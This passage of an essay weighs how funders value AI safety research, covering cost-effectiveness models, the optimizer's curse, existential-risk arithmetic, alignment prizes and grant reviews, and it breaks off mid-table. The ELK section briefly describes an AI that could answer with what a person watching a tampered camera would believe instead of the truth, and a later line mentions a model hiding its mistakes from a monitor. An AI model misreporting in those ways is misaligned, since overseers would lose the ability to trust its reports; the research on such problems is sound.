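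Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first payments totaled more than $700,000. The model allocates a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as that fund receives more, so the actual payments were about a third of one step. If nobody else followed the recommendations, a split designed for $200 million would spread the first $700,000 more widely than diminishing returns justify.

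The *Frequently asked questions* also overstate the case for building such models, claiming that when donors are allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on modelling. But 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000, and covering the cost would take a 0.5% improvement. That is still modest if causes differ as much as Rethink Priorities believes, but donors would have to use the model to allocate far more money than the first round distributed.

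Some of that money may come from donors who use the model without accepting its defaults. Donor Compass, a free online tool, asks four questions about a user's values and beliefs and produces a personal allocation, and an advanced mode shows every input. A critic commenting on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* said the simple version asked so few questions that he hardly felt consulted. Donors giving more than $500,000 to the fund can submit their preferred allocation.

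### What critics dispute

Nick Laing, a forum commenter, thought the team that built the model leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and worried that this could affect the many judgments the model requires. Davis replied that the project's leader had started out in global health research, that the assumptions were public, and that critics should point to particular choices. Laing thought it was still fair to examine the team, because no other group was building a comparable model. Publishing the assumptions makes a biased input easier to find, but it helps less with choices that affect every input, such as which effects to count.

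Vasco Grilo questioned one of these choices. Campaigns for chickens change how much land farmers use, which may affect far more soil animals than chickens. Rethink Priorities leaves such effects out because nobody knows how large they are or whether they are good or bad, and Grilo asked why it still counts effects more than 500 years away. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities answered that researchers have established methods for modelling extinction, and that people broadly agree it would be bad. Laing would leave out both the effects on soil animals and those more than 500 years away.

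Duffy's answer justifies counting the value of preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that the AI fund's grants make extinction less likely. Laing noted elsewhere in the discussion that people still argue about whether work on AI risk has done more good than harm. *Methodology* lists a related weakness, which may matter most for AI policy, where one grantee's mistake can hurt the chances of others trying to influence the same governments.

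Grilo also asked about the estimate of how many hens a charity helps per dollar, and Duffy discovered that she had published the range as 3.6 to 22 when it should have been 3.6 to 29. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, she also explained that the best figures she could find were averages for past spending. She had discounted one of them by 70% as a rough guess at the value of the next dollar.

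Hens are one of the easier cases because charities can count them. Estimates for AI work also go out of date faster. In a 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel gave the example of research on the inner workings of AI models, which can come into and go out of fashion within a few years. An organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election.

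## How noise and assumptions distort the estimates

A donor with one of these models will usually want to fund the project with the highest expected value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that this is a mistake when the inputs are mostly guesses. He imagined someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but whose wild guess is that giving $1,000 to medical research could save two lives. If they compared only the two estimates, they would fund the research and let the child drown.

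Commenters pointed out that this is not an argument against maximising expected value. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that Karnofsky was really criticising the treatment of raw estimates as expected values.

### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Karnofsky wanted evaluators to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning the value they would have expected of such a project before seeing the estimate. His example was BeerAdvocate, a website whose ranking formula in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97 under this formula, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

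Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky based the adjustment on the spread of the prior and the likely size of the estimate's error. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is an average of the prior and the raw estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The same formula works on logarithms, which suit research better.

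Suppose a typical alignment grant is worth 1, or 0 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and that true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale. About 90% of grants are then worth between 0.15 and 6.6. An evaluator estimates that one grant is worth 100, or 2 on the scale, using a method with a standard error of 1, which means that it is typically wrong by a factor of ten. The prior gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4 and the estimate a weight of 1/1² = 1, so the adjusted value is

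(4 × 0 + 1 × 2) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.4

and 10^0.4 is about 2.5. A grant that looked 100 times as good as a typical one is probably about 2.5 times as good.

Estimators often try to be careful by cutting their result to 10% or 20% of its original size. Karnofsky objected to using a fixed percentage because the right cut depends on how weak the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. He considered an extravagant claim with an error as large as the claimed value. If ordinary actions have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claimed value of *X* shrinks to *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so larger unsupported claims end up with smaller adjusted values.

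More evidence reduces the shrinkage if it is independent. If four independent methods had each valued the grant at 100 with the same margin of error, their combined weight would equal the prior's, and the adjusted value would be 10. Four models that take their key input from the same forum post would be barely more informative than one.

The result also depends heavily on how much the evaluator thinks grants really differ:

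| Standard deviation of the prior | 90% of grants are worth | A grant estimated at 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 to 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.02 to 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.0005 to 1,950 | 40 |

A commenter, David Barry, used the same kind of reasoning to explain a dispute between GiveWell and Giving What We Can. He took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed that this describes a charity in the best 5%. A typical charity would then need $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but $260 if they span one. Barry suspected that the two groups disagreed mainly about this spread.

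Karnofsky did not think anyone could write down a good prior for charities, because people can always argue about which projects count as comparable. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it.

### Why the top estimate disappoints

Ranking projects by estimated value makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the highest estimate in a list tends to be too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. Projects reach the top partly through merit and partly through errors in their favour.

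Their illustration has three options that are all worth exactly 0, each estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This average rises with the number of options, to about 1.74 for 15 options and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 for 30. If 15 equally good papers each get an estimate that is typically wrong by one order of magnitude, the highest estimate will be about 1.74 orders of magnitude too high on average, making that paper look about 54 times as good as it is. Dividing the money among the top three papers doesn't solve this, because their estimates are still 1.3 orders of magnitude too high on average, a factor of 20.

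These figures assume independent errors. If half the variance comes from an error that affects all 15 papers equally, such as an inflated view of how much the whole topic matters, the factor of 54 falls to about 17. Papers on one topic share many such errors, so the curse should distort a ranking within alignment less than it distorts a comparison between alignment and malaria.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stressed that picking the highest estimate can still be a good decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged, so the top one is still the best bet and the donor's only mistake is to expect too much from it.

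Unequal noise leads to bad choices. In the 2026 article *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with a typical estimation error of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with an error of 200. The speculative projects were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. A donor who ignored them and chose the grounded project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

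Smith and Winkler's correction is the same shrinkage that Karnofsky recommended. It multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a grounded one. Using this rule, titotal's simulated donor chose a grounded project about 90% of the time and did better than with the simpler strategies.

But titotal invented the errors and so knew their size. A real evaluator sees only the estimates, whose spread combines true differences with errors. In the first experiment on pairwise comparison, even the participant with the narrowest scale gave 15 documents values spanning five orders of magnitude. If errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude account for part of that spread, the true values have a standard deviation of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and correcting for the errors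 lowers an estimate of 100 to about 15. Grant applications would vary less than those documents did, so for them even 15 is probably too high.

GiveWell does not explicitly adjust for the optimizer's curse, but it does discount weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the result rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal was not sure this is enough, and found no discussion of the curse in connection with Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, where it ought to matter more. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* had a similar worry about AI safety research, because its value is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of cash transfers.

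Giving up numbers does not avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares how they feel about several groups is also choosing the best-looking option under uncertainty. titotal expected gut feelings to make the curse worse by adding another source of error.

### Whether shrinking throws away the best work

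People who think research value is heavy-tailed can reasonably object that the evaluator's main job is to recognise the few best papers, and that strong shrinkage makes this nearly impossible. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and an error of 1, an estimate would have to reach 10 billion for the evaluator to conclude that a paper was worth 100.

Ord made a related point in his comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed with adjusting estimates but thought that the right prior is not always a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that 99 papers in 100 are worth 1 and the other is worth 100. The average paper is then worth about 2, the same as under the bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the two priors treat an estimate of 100 very differently:

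| Typical error of the estimate | Expected value, bell-curve prior | Expected value, one hit in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Half an order of magnitude | 14 | 97 |

These are means, so the first figure is higher than the median of 2.5 calculated earlier. Under the second prior, the rougher estimate gives the paper only a 7% chance of being a hit, but the better one raises the chance to 97%. Reading a promising paper carefully is therefore worth far more if value is heavy-tailed, but a ten-minute judgment is poor evidence under either prior.

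Large differences between the options' true values also weaken the curse. The table gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values, where each estimate has a typical error of one order of magnitude. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures to correct a mistake in their simulation.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best |
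|---|---|---|
| None | 7 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 73% |
| 100 times | 1.6 times | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 times | 98% |

The original paper implied an overestimate of only 1.7 times for the tenfold gap, so the curse fades more slowly than that paper suggested. If alignment papers really differ in value by factors of a thousand, ranking them by crude estimates will usually put the best one first. If they differ by factors of ten or less, the top of the ranking will often be wrong.

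### Thorstad on the value of surviving

Shrinkage deals with noise in an estimate, but an estimate can also be wrong because its model leaves something out. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations of the value of reducing existential risk often make such mistakes. The paper starts from Nick Bostrom's well-known argument that if Earth can support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

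The arithmetic is correct only if "risk" means the total risk over the whole billion years. People today mostly influence the risk in their own century. A tiny cut in the total risk can require a huge cut in the risk in every century, as in SoGive's calculation. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk per century below about two in a million, while many writers who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

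By the same arithmetic, averting a microdoom in one century lowers the total risk by less than a microdoom if later centuries are also risky. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and somebody lowers it by one in a million in this century alone. The chance of surviving ten centuries, including this one, then rises by only about 0.13 microdooms (0.8⁹ of the reduction), because humanity still has to survive the other nine.

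Thorstad also argues that modellers ignore background risk, the danger from everything their project doesn't address. He reworked a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by one-hundredth. In one version of their model, this cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money also reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, far above the roughly $100 per year of life that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for global health.

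The same reasoning gives a value for a microdoom averted this century. If the risk in every century is *r*, humanity can expect about 1/*r* more centuries. With ten billion people alive, each century contains a trillion years of life, so

years of life saved = 0.000001 × 1 trillion ÷ *r*

| Risk in each later century | Years of life saved per microdoom | Value at $100 per year of life |
|---|---|---|
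| 20% | 5 million | $500 million |
| 1% | 100 million | $10 billion |
| 0.01% | 10 billion | $1 trillion |

High risk makes averting each microdoom less valuable, as long as the danger persists. Thorstad calls this a "dialectical flip", since people who stress how dangerous the future is may be weakening their own case. They can avoid this problem by arguing for the Time of Perils hypothesis, which holds that risk will soon fall to a very low level for good. Thorstad thinks people underestimate how much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on this hypothesis.

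Thorstad's last correction concerns population. Modellers often multiply the number of people a planet could support by the time available, but demographers expect the population to peak this century and then decline. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born if present fertility trends continue. On that projection, averting a microdoom protects at most 30,000 future lives, compared with 10 billion on Bostrom's figures. Thorstad admits such long-range projections may be wrong.

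The lowest value in the table is still 50 times the highest price Zhang would pay for a microdoom, so Thorstad's corrections don't show that AI safety is a poor use of money. They do remove most of the margin for error. If a microdoom is worth $1 trillion, a model could overstate what researchers achieve by a factor of up to 100,000 and Zhang's highest price would still be worth paying. If it is worth $500 million, the margin is only a factor of 50, and the models in earlier sections differ from each other by more than that.

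Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replied that the case for reducing extinction risk survives Thorstad's argument, and began from the possibility of a future with as many as 10^52 people. Such a future can dominate a donor's estimate even if the donor thinks it unlikely. Someone who is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, and sees a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01%, should expect averting a microdoom to save about 105 million years of life. About 95% of that comes from the 1% chance.

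### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Whether a 1% belief should decide the matter depends on how the donor reasons. Karnofsky later distinguished two styles of reasoning, in an essay that a commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes at length. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. Nearly all the models of risk reduction work this way. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a formal model, the record of similar projects and expert opinion, and weighs their conclusions.

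In a chain, one enormous number multiplies everything else, so a weak argument can greatly change the result. A cluster thinker limits the weight of an uncertain perspective however extreme its conclusion, so a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another counts for no more than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times as good. Karnofsky thought cluster thinking was better for choosing what to do, partly because successful forecasting systems combine several models and don't let any one of them dominate.

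Another commenter replied that this evidence concerns systems that average predictions, while Karnofsky wanted people to weigh decisions. A donor who averages several models and then maximises expected value can still end up following the most extreme one. Limiting that model's influence requires a different rule, such as the bargaining that Rethink Priorities favours, but such a rule also gives an extreme argument that happens to be right no more weight than a modest one.

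Alex Berger of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, wrote in the same discussion that the optimizer's curse also affects his organisation. He gave it as one of many reasons for dividing money among several worldviews.

Karnofsky still saw an important use for sequence thinking, because it lets people reach surprising conclusions and makes them state their assumptions, which helps discussion. In 2011 he had acknowledged the appeal of formulas that outsiders can check, but thought that very rough ones lose more in accuracy than they gain in openness. Readers could correct the published risk figure in Hazem's calculator, for example, but they could not account for harm by changing the inputs, because the model had no term for it. A "pessimistic scenario" has the same limitation, since it lowers a model's numbers without adding the factors the model left out. Thorstad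 suspects that if modellers missed three important factors, they have probably missed others.

An explicit model does, however, let people find the source of a disagreement. Suppose two donors disagree about the value of averting a microdoom this century. They can put their own inputs into the formula and change them one at a time. Raising the population from 8 billion to 10 billion increases the answer by a quarter, while lowering the risk in later centuries from 20% per century to 0.01% multiplies it by 2,000. If their answers differ by a factor of a thousand, they can stop arguing about population and compare their reasons for expecting later risk to be high or low.

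## Prizes, votes and later reviews of finished research

A donor who uses a model of risk has to guess what research will achieve. Evaluators who wait until the work is finished can read it, and some have given it a price or a score. They still have trouble judging its worth, because much alignment research concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, so nobody can yet test whether it works on them. Evaluators therefore rely mostly on what respected researchers think of it.

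### The AI Alignment Prize

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than people. Paul Christiano provided the money and made the final decision. Entries could be any length but had to be first published online in November or December 2017. The only stated criteria were novelty and relevance, and the judging was to be subjective.

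The organisers received more entries than they expected and tripled the money. They then ran three more rounds:

| Round closed | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The total is $60,000, although LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, which lists the same four sums, gives it as $50,000.

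Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, gave the $5,000 first prize to Scott Garrabrant for "Goodhart Taxonomy", the post on Goodhart's law that grew into the reference paper in Sempere's first experiment. They praised it for breaking down a familiar idea in a new way. A colleague who worked on the paper with Garrabrant entered it in the next round, where it won nothing. The judges may have felt they had already rewarded the idea.

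Neither result gives much information about the paper's value. At the lowest price Linch Zhang suggested for a microdoom, $1 million, a $5,000 prize would match the value of a post that averted 0.005 microdooms. The organisers set the amounts according to their budget, not by this kind of calculation, and the ranking is more informative than the dollar amounts.

The judges mostly cited qualities that a reader can see straight away. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to a paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for its detailed and rigorous account of the sources of misalignment, and rewarded Alex Zhu's posts partly for the discussion they had started. In the third round, they praised Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda for explaining her choice of problems concretely enough for people to disagree with it. One first-round winner received $2,000 because the judges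 liked the philosophical ideas around his proposal, although they were "not fans" of the overall proposal. They announced the first-round results about two weeks after the deadline, too soon for anybody to have built on the work.

### Paying for good work or for extra work

A reader objected to the prize for Everitt and Hutter, arguing that their 67-page paper must have been in progress before the contest, so the money hadn't caused it. The reply evidently came from Christiano, since its writer would have kept any prize money that wasn't awarded. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money. He also thought that if the judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would need to make the prize look decisive. Others agreed that the ideal would be to reward work the prize had caused, but couldn't think of a rule that would identify it.

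The objector asked what the prize added, while the judges asked what the paper added. A funder deciding whether prizes are a good use of money needs to know what the prize added, and there is a little evidence on this. Garrabrant said that his post had sat one-fifth written in his drafts for months and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. Kosoy thought she probably would not have written her agenda without the prize, or would have written it much later. However, a few readers said that they had considered entering but had done no extra work.

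Alexander Turner won $2,500 in the third round for two posts on limiting an AI's side effects. He said he spent five to ten hours a week on the first for a few months, and about 13 hours on the second. If "a few months" means three, he earned roughly $17 to $32 an hour, which is near a student's wage and below estimates of what alignment research is worth.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the AI Alignment Prize because participation kept falling (*Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, 2019). Slepnev commented that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige mattered more and that the prize had too little of it. Another commenter expected the decline to stop by itself, because each remaining entrant had a better chance of winning. The amount paid per entry rose fivefold over the year and participation still fell, but entrants could not have known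 about the rise in advance, since the organisers had promised only $10,000 for each of the last three rounds. A third commenter thought early entrants gave up when they saw the polished winning entries from professional researchers.

Another reader thought a year was too short to judge a prize's effect. If research output is heavy-tailed, a prize would at first go to established people who would have done the work anyway. It would change what others do only once they believed the money would keep coming.

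### Prizes for surviving counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, ran a larger contest in early 2022 with a more definite rule. It concerned "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it has worked out. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows it in place. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but it is hard to train the AI to say so, because it could score equally well in training by saying whatever a person watching the screen would believe.

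In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any training method that survived every counterexample ARC had described. A method that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break it. This contest was closer to a direct test than the Alignment Prize, because anyone can look for the flaw in a method. But nobody trained a model, and the test cases were situations ARC's researchers had imagined.

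The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. No proposal earned the $50,000 prize. Several contained ideas new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC did not consider the money paid for those wasted, because it also wanted to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute.

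ARC warned that failing to win did not reliably mean that a proposal lacked value, because some interesting ideas did not meet the rule. Its standards had also shifted between the two halves of the contest. One entrant who had received an honourable mention objected that the published counterexample did not apply to his method. The first judge to reply put the method in a different category, then admitted that he had misremembered it and gave a new reason why it would fail. The entrant rewrote the method more precisely, but the judge still found details missing. The rule about counterexamples gave them something specific to argue over, but applying it still required a judge who understood the entry.

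Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, an early winner, received $10,000. His scholarship was one of the nine grants in Sempere's second experiment. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

ARC also paid four people for proposals they had made before the contest. One of them, David Dalrymple, used the Shapley value to share his $5,000. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* and its comments, he thought he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. Count the idea as worth 1. Dalrymple alone would then produce 0.5 on average, Viteri's comment alone would produce 0, and the two together produce 1. Viteri's share is

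(0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

or $1,250, which Dalrymple asked ARC to pass on. The calculation is simple because only two people were involved and one of them was willing to guess the probability.

Later prizes have been larger. Open Philanthropy (2023) paid $50,000 for each of the two best essays in a contest about its views on AI, and $37,500 for each second prize. It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament that produced the superforecasters' 0.38%, and considered the tournament the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. Open Philanthropy has an unusually clear reason to pay for such work, since changing its mind would change how it spends its money. In the same year ALTER, a non-profit organisation, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to Kosoy's agenda, nearly seven times what the agenda itself had won. This suggests that the agenda lasted, but ALTER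 was already working on it and so was not an independent judge.

### Buying shares in past work

Two years before the Alignment Prize, Christiano and Katja Grace tried to set prices for finished work by buying it. They invented the "certificate of impact", which someone who has done something good can sell afterwards, in whole or in part. In *Explaining impact purchases*, Kuhn reported selling half of a blog post on donation matching. Because the buyers owned half of the post's altruistic consequences, he told readers to give him only half as much credit for the good deed.

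Christiano and Grace planned to spend $10,000 in 2015. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) shows how they valued Kuhn's post:

1. Effective altruists and related groups raised about $500,000 a year through donation matching.
2. A full understanding of matching would improve this by about $6,000 a year.
3. Kuhn's post supplied about a thirtieth of a full understanding.
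4. The benefit would last three years.

They estimated that the post was worth $6,000 × 3 / 30 = $600 in extra donations, and paid $600 for half of it, twice what they thought that half was worth. They paid $400 for 3% of the credit for organising a set of parties for readers of a novel, which values the whole at about $13,300, compared with their estimate of $5,000. They used the estimates only to compare submissions, so a mistake that doubled all of them would not have changed the comparison.

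In the next round, Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Impact Purchase*, valued the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne at $70,000 and paid $1,000 for one-seventieth of it. In the third round they paid $1,700 for another seventieth, which implies $119,000 for the whole, while another buyer paid $200 for 0.4%, which implies $50,000. Within a few months, the same past work had three valuations, the highest 2.4 times the lowest. The group's achievements in 2013 had not changed, but the prices moved with the buyers' budgets and with what else was for sale.

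Even in hindsight, the buyers did not put a value on three of the eight submissions in the first round. They thought the benefits of mentoring were too hard to assess, and for the other two they could not easily separate the seller's contribution from other people's. The buyers also preferred to buy once impact was easier to see, so a seller loses money by selling early. They expected their valuation of a group in Madison, for example, to rise as its effects became clearer.

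Evaluation was also slow for such small sums. Christiano and Grace expected it to get easier once they had a stock of similar projects with known prices. They compared evaluating projects to buying ketchup, where a shopper judges a new bottle against familiar ones instead of working out from first principles what ketchup does for their life. With only half of their $10,000 spent, they announced a simpler last round in *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015). Sellers submitted one sentence and a price.

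Neither buyer purchased any alignment research. The nearest thing on offer was a chapter of a doctoral thesis on moral enhancement and the complexity of human values. Christiano and Grace were so unsure about its content that they thought they were very unlikely to value it more than its author did. Another buyer thought it quite valuable. He estimated how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would take to write something similar, how good the chapter was compared with the institute's usual work, and what the institute's researchers cost. This replacement-cost method gives a figure for research whose effects nobody can trace, but it assumes that the institute's work was worth what it cost.

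### What became of 23 grants

Later reviews of grantees assess whether a funder's past grants succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund is a charitable fund that supports AI safety among other causes. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what had happened to grants the fund had made at least two years earlier. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest.

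| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, though it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The top two rows account for about 40% of the money but 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%. The result depends mainly on six grants about which he found little. If all six succeeded, the success rate would be 74% of grants. He first assumed that grantees with no trace online had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

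The categories measure success against expectations, so they cannot show which grant did the most good. A modest project that went slightly better than planned ranks above an ambitious one that fell short but still achieved more. The categories do provide a rough check on the expectations. Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which is consistent with expectations that were about right on average.

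One of Sempere's two published examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view, and guessed 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its real value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which he had no data on.

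He showed the other assessments to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them, because a public verdict might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and a wrong one would do disproportionate harm. Because the ratings are private, outsiders can't check them and grantees can't correct them.

### Votes, ratings and the judgment of peers

LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announced the Alignment Prize, also reviews older work. Each year its users vote on posts from an earlier year, when they have had time to see which ones they still use. Each voter has a limited number of points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. Suppose that a vote of strength *n* uses *n*² points. Each extra unit of strength then takes about 2*n* points, so someone who cares three times as much about one post as another does best to give it three times the strength. Votes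 can therefore reflect relative values, but a vote of strength 100 would use 10,000 points, so voters with only a few hundred cannot indicate that one post is worth a hundred times as much as another. Combined scores will make the best posts look closer to the rest than some voters believe they are.

The forum has also paid people to write reviews. In one year it paid $100 each for four reviews, including one of an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and one of a beginner's guide to an alignment problem. These payments were for the reviewers' work, so they don't measure the value of the posts.

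The Unjournal pays experts to rate public papers, mostly in economics and policy. Its reviewers place each paper on a percentile scale and give a 90% interval. Percentiles are easy to understand, but equal steps on the scale are not equal steps in value. If papers' values are lognormal with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, moving from the 50th to the 54th percentile makes a paper 1.3 times as valuable, while moving from the 95th to the 99th makes it 4.8 times as valuable. Under the same assumption, an interval from the 90th to the 99th percentile may look narrow but covers an elevenfold range in value.

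All of these scores depend on peers, who often read, cite, train and fund one another. Some alignment work allows a more direct check. If a team claims that its monitor catches a model that hides its mistakes, other people can plant mistakes and count how many the monitor finds. Kosoy's research agenda and Garrabrant's taxonomy contain no prediction that an experiment could settle so quickly. Evaluators who funded only work that passes such tests would neglect conceptual research, but those who rely on reputation cannot easily tell a good idea from a fashionable one.

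When peer judgement is the only evidence, an organiser can at least measure how much the judges agree by giving the same entries to two panels that don't confer. The researchers in the *TASTE* study barely agreed with each other about proposals, but finished work may be easier to judge. The Alignment Prize can't be used to test this, because one person had the final say on every entry.

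## What funders rely on when they decide

Most people who publish estimates of research value have asked funders to treat them as an aid. Zhang said this about his price for a basis point, and the developers of Rethink Priorities' 2023 model said it about the model's defaults. However, Rethink Priorities lets a newer model divide the money in its Cross-Cause Fund, arguing that fixed shares for each cause become outdated, though the first payments were small. The larger funders of alignment research use other kinds of numbers. Staff at Coefficient Giving write forecasts, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund vote on a scale, and advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund draw curves.

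### Written cases at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

A grant investigator first writes up the case for each grant, their reservations and the practical details. A typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. The organisation has cut steps from this procedure to save time. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

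Staff also write about the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects they might start, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which is written for prospective trainees. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, neglectedness is how little money and labour already go to it, and tractability is how much of it further work would solve. Multiplying numbers for all three would give the good done per dollar, so together they form a rough cost-effectiveness model. But a write-up can also cover them in words alone, and MATS does not list calculations among the trainees' tasks. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that the organisation's decisions relied crucially on uncertain, subjective judgments, including about what would happen without the grant.

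Coefficient Giving has a minimum standard. Its 2026 post refers to grants "clearly above our bar" but gives no figure for the bar. Open Philanthropy once estimated $20 billion per basis point, but that figure is a poor substitute because it did not come from work on AI.

The choice of price would make a large difference. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. At $20 billion per basis point, the grant would have to avert 0.8 microdooms to be worth making. At Zhang's prices, it would have to avert between 16 and 160. Coefficient Giving mentions the grant without giving such an estimate.

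### Better proposals and scarce staff

A model can only rank proposals that already exist, and much of the AI team's work is getting better ones. Staff write calls for proposals, pitch neglected topics to researchers and look for founders for organisations the team thinks should exist. One technical grantmaker reported spending most of his time this way. In one case, an applicant asked him for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. After several conversations, he gave the applicant and a colleague $1 million to attempt a more ambitious project in formal software verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. They founded a company, which later raised money from investors.

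The founders say they would probably not have been so ambitious without the grant. Their success with investors doesn't show that the company makes AI safer. But even a perfect estimate of the $10,000 experiment's value would have left out the larger project, because nobody had thought of it yet.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact. It expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If hours are scarcer than money, value per dollar is no longer the right way to rank grants. Consider two invented proposals, with the bar set at the good a dollar would do if the funder kept it for later:

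| | Small grant | Large grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $10 million |
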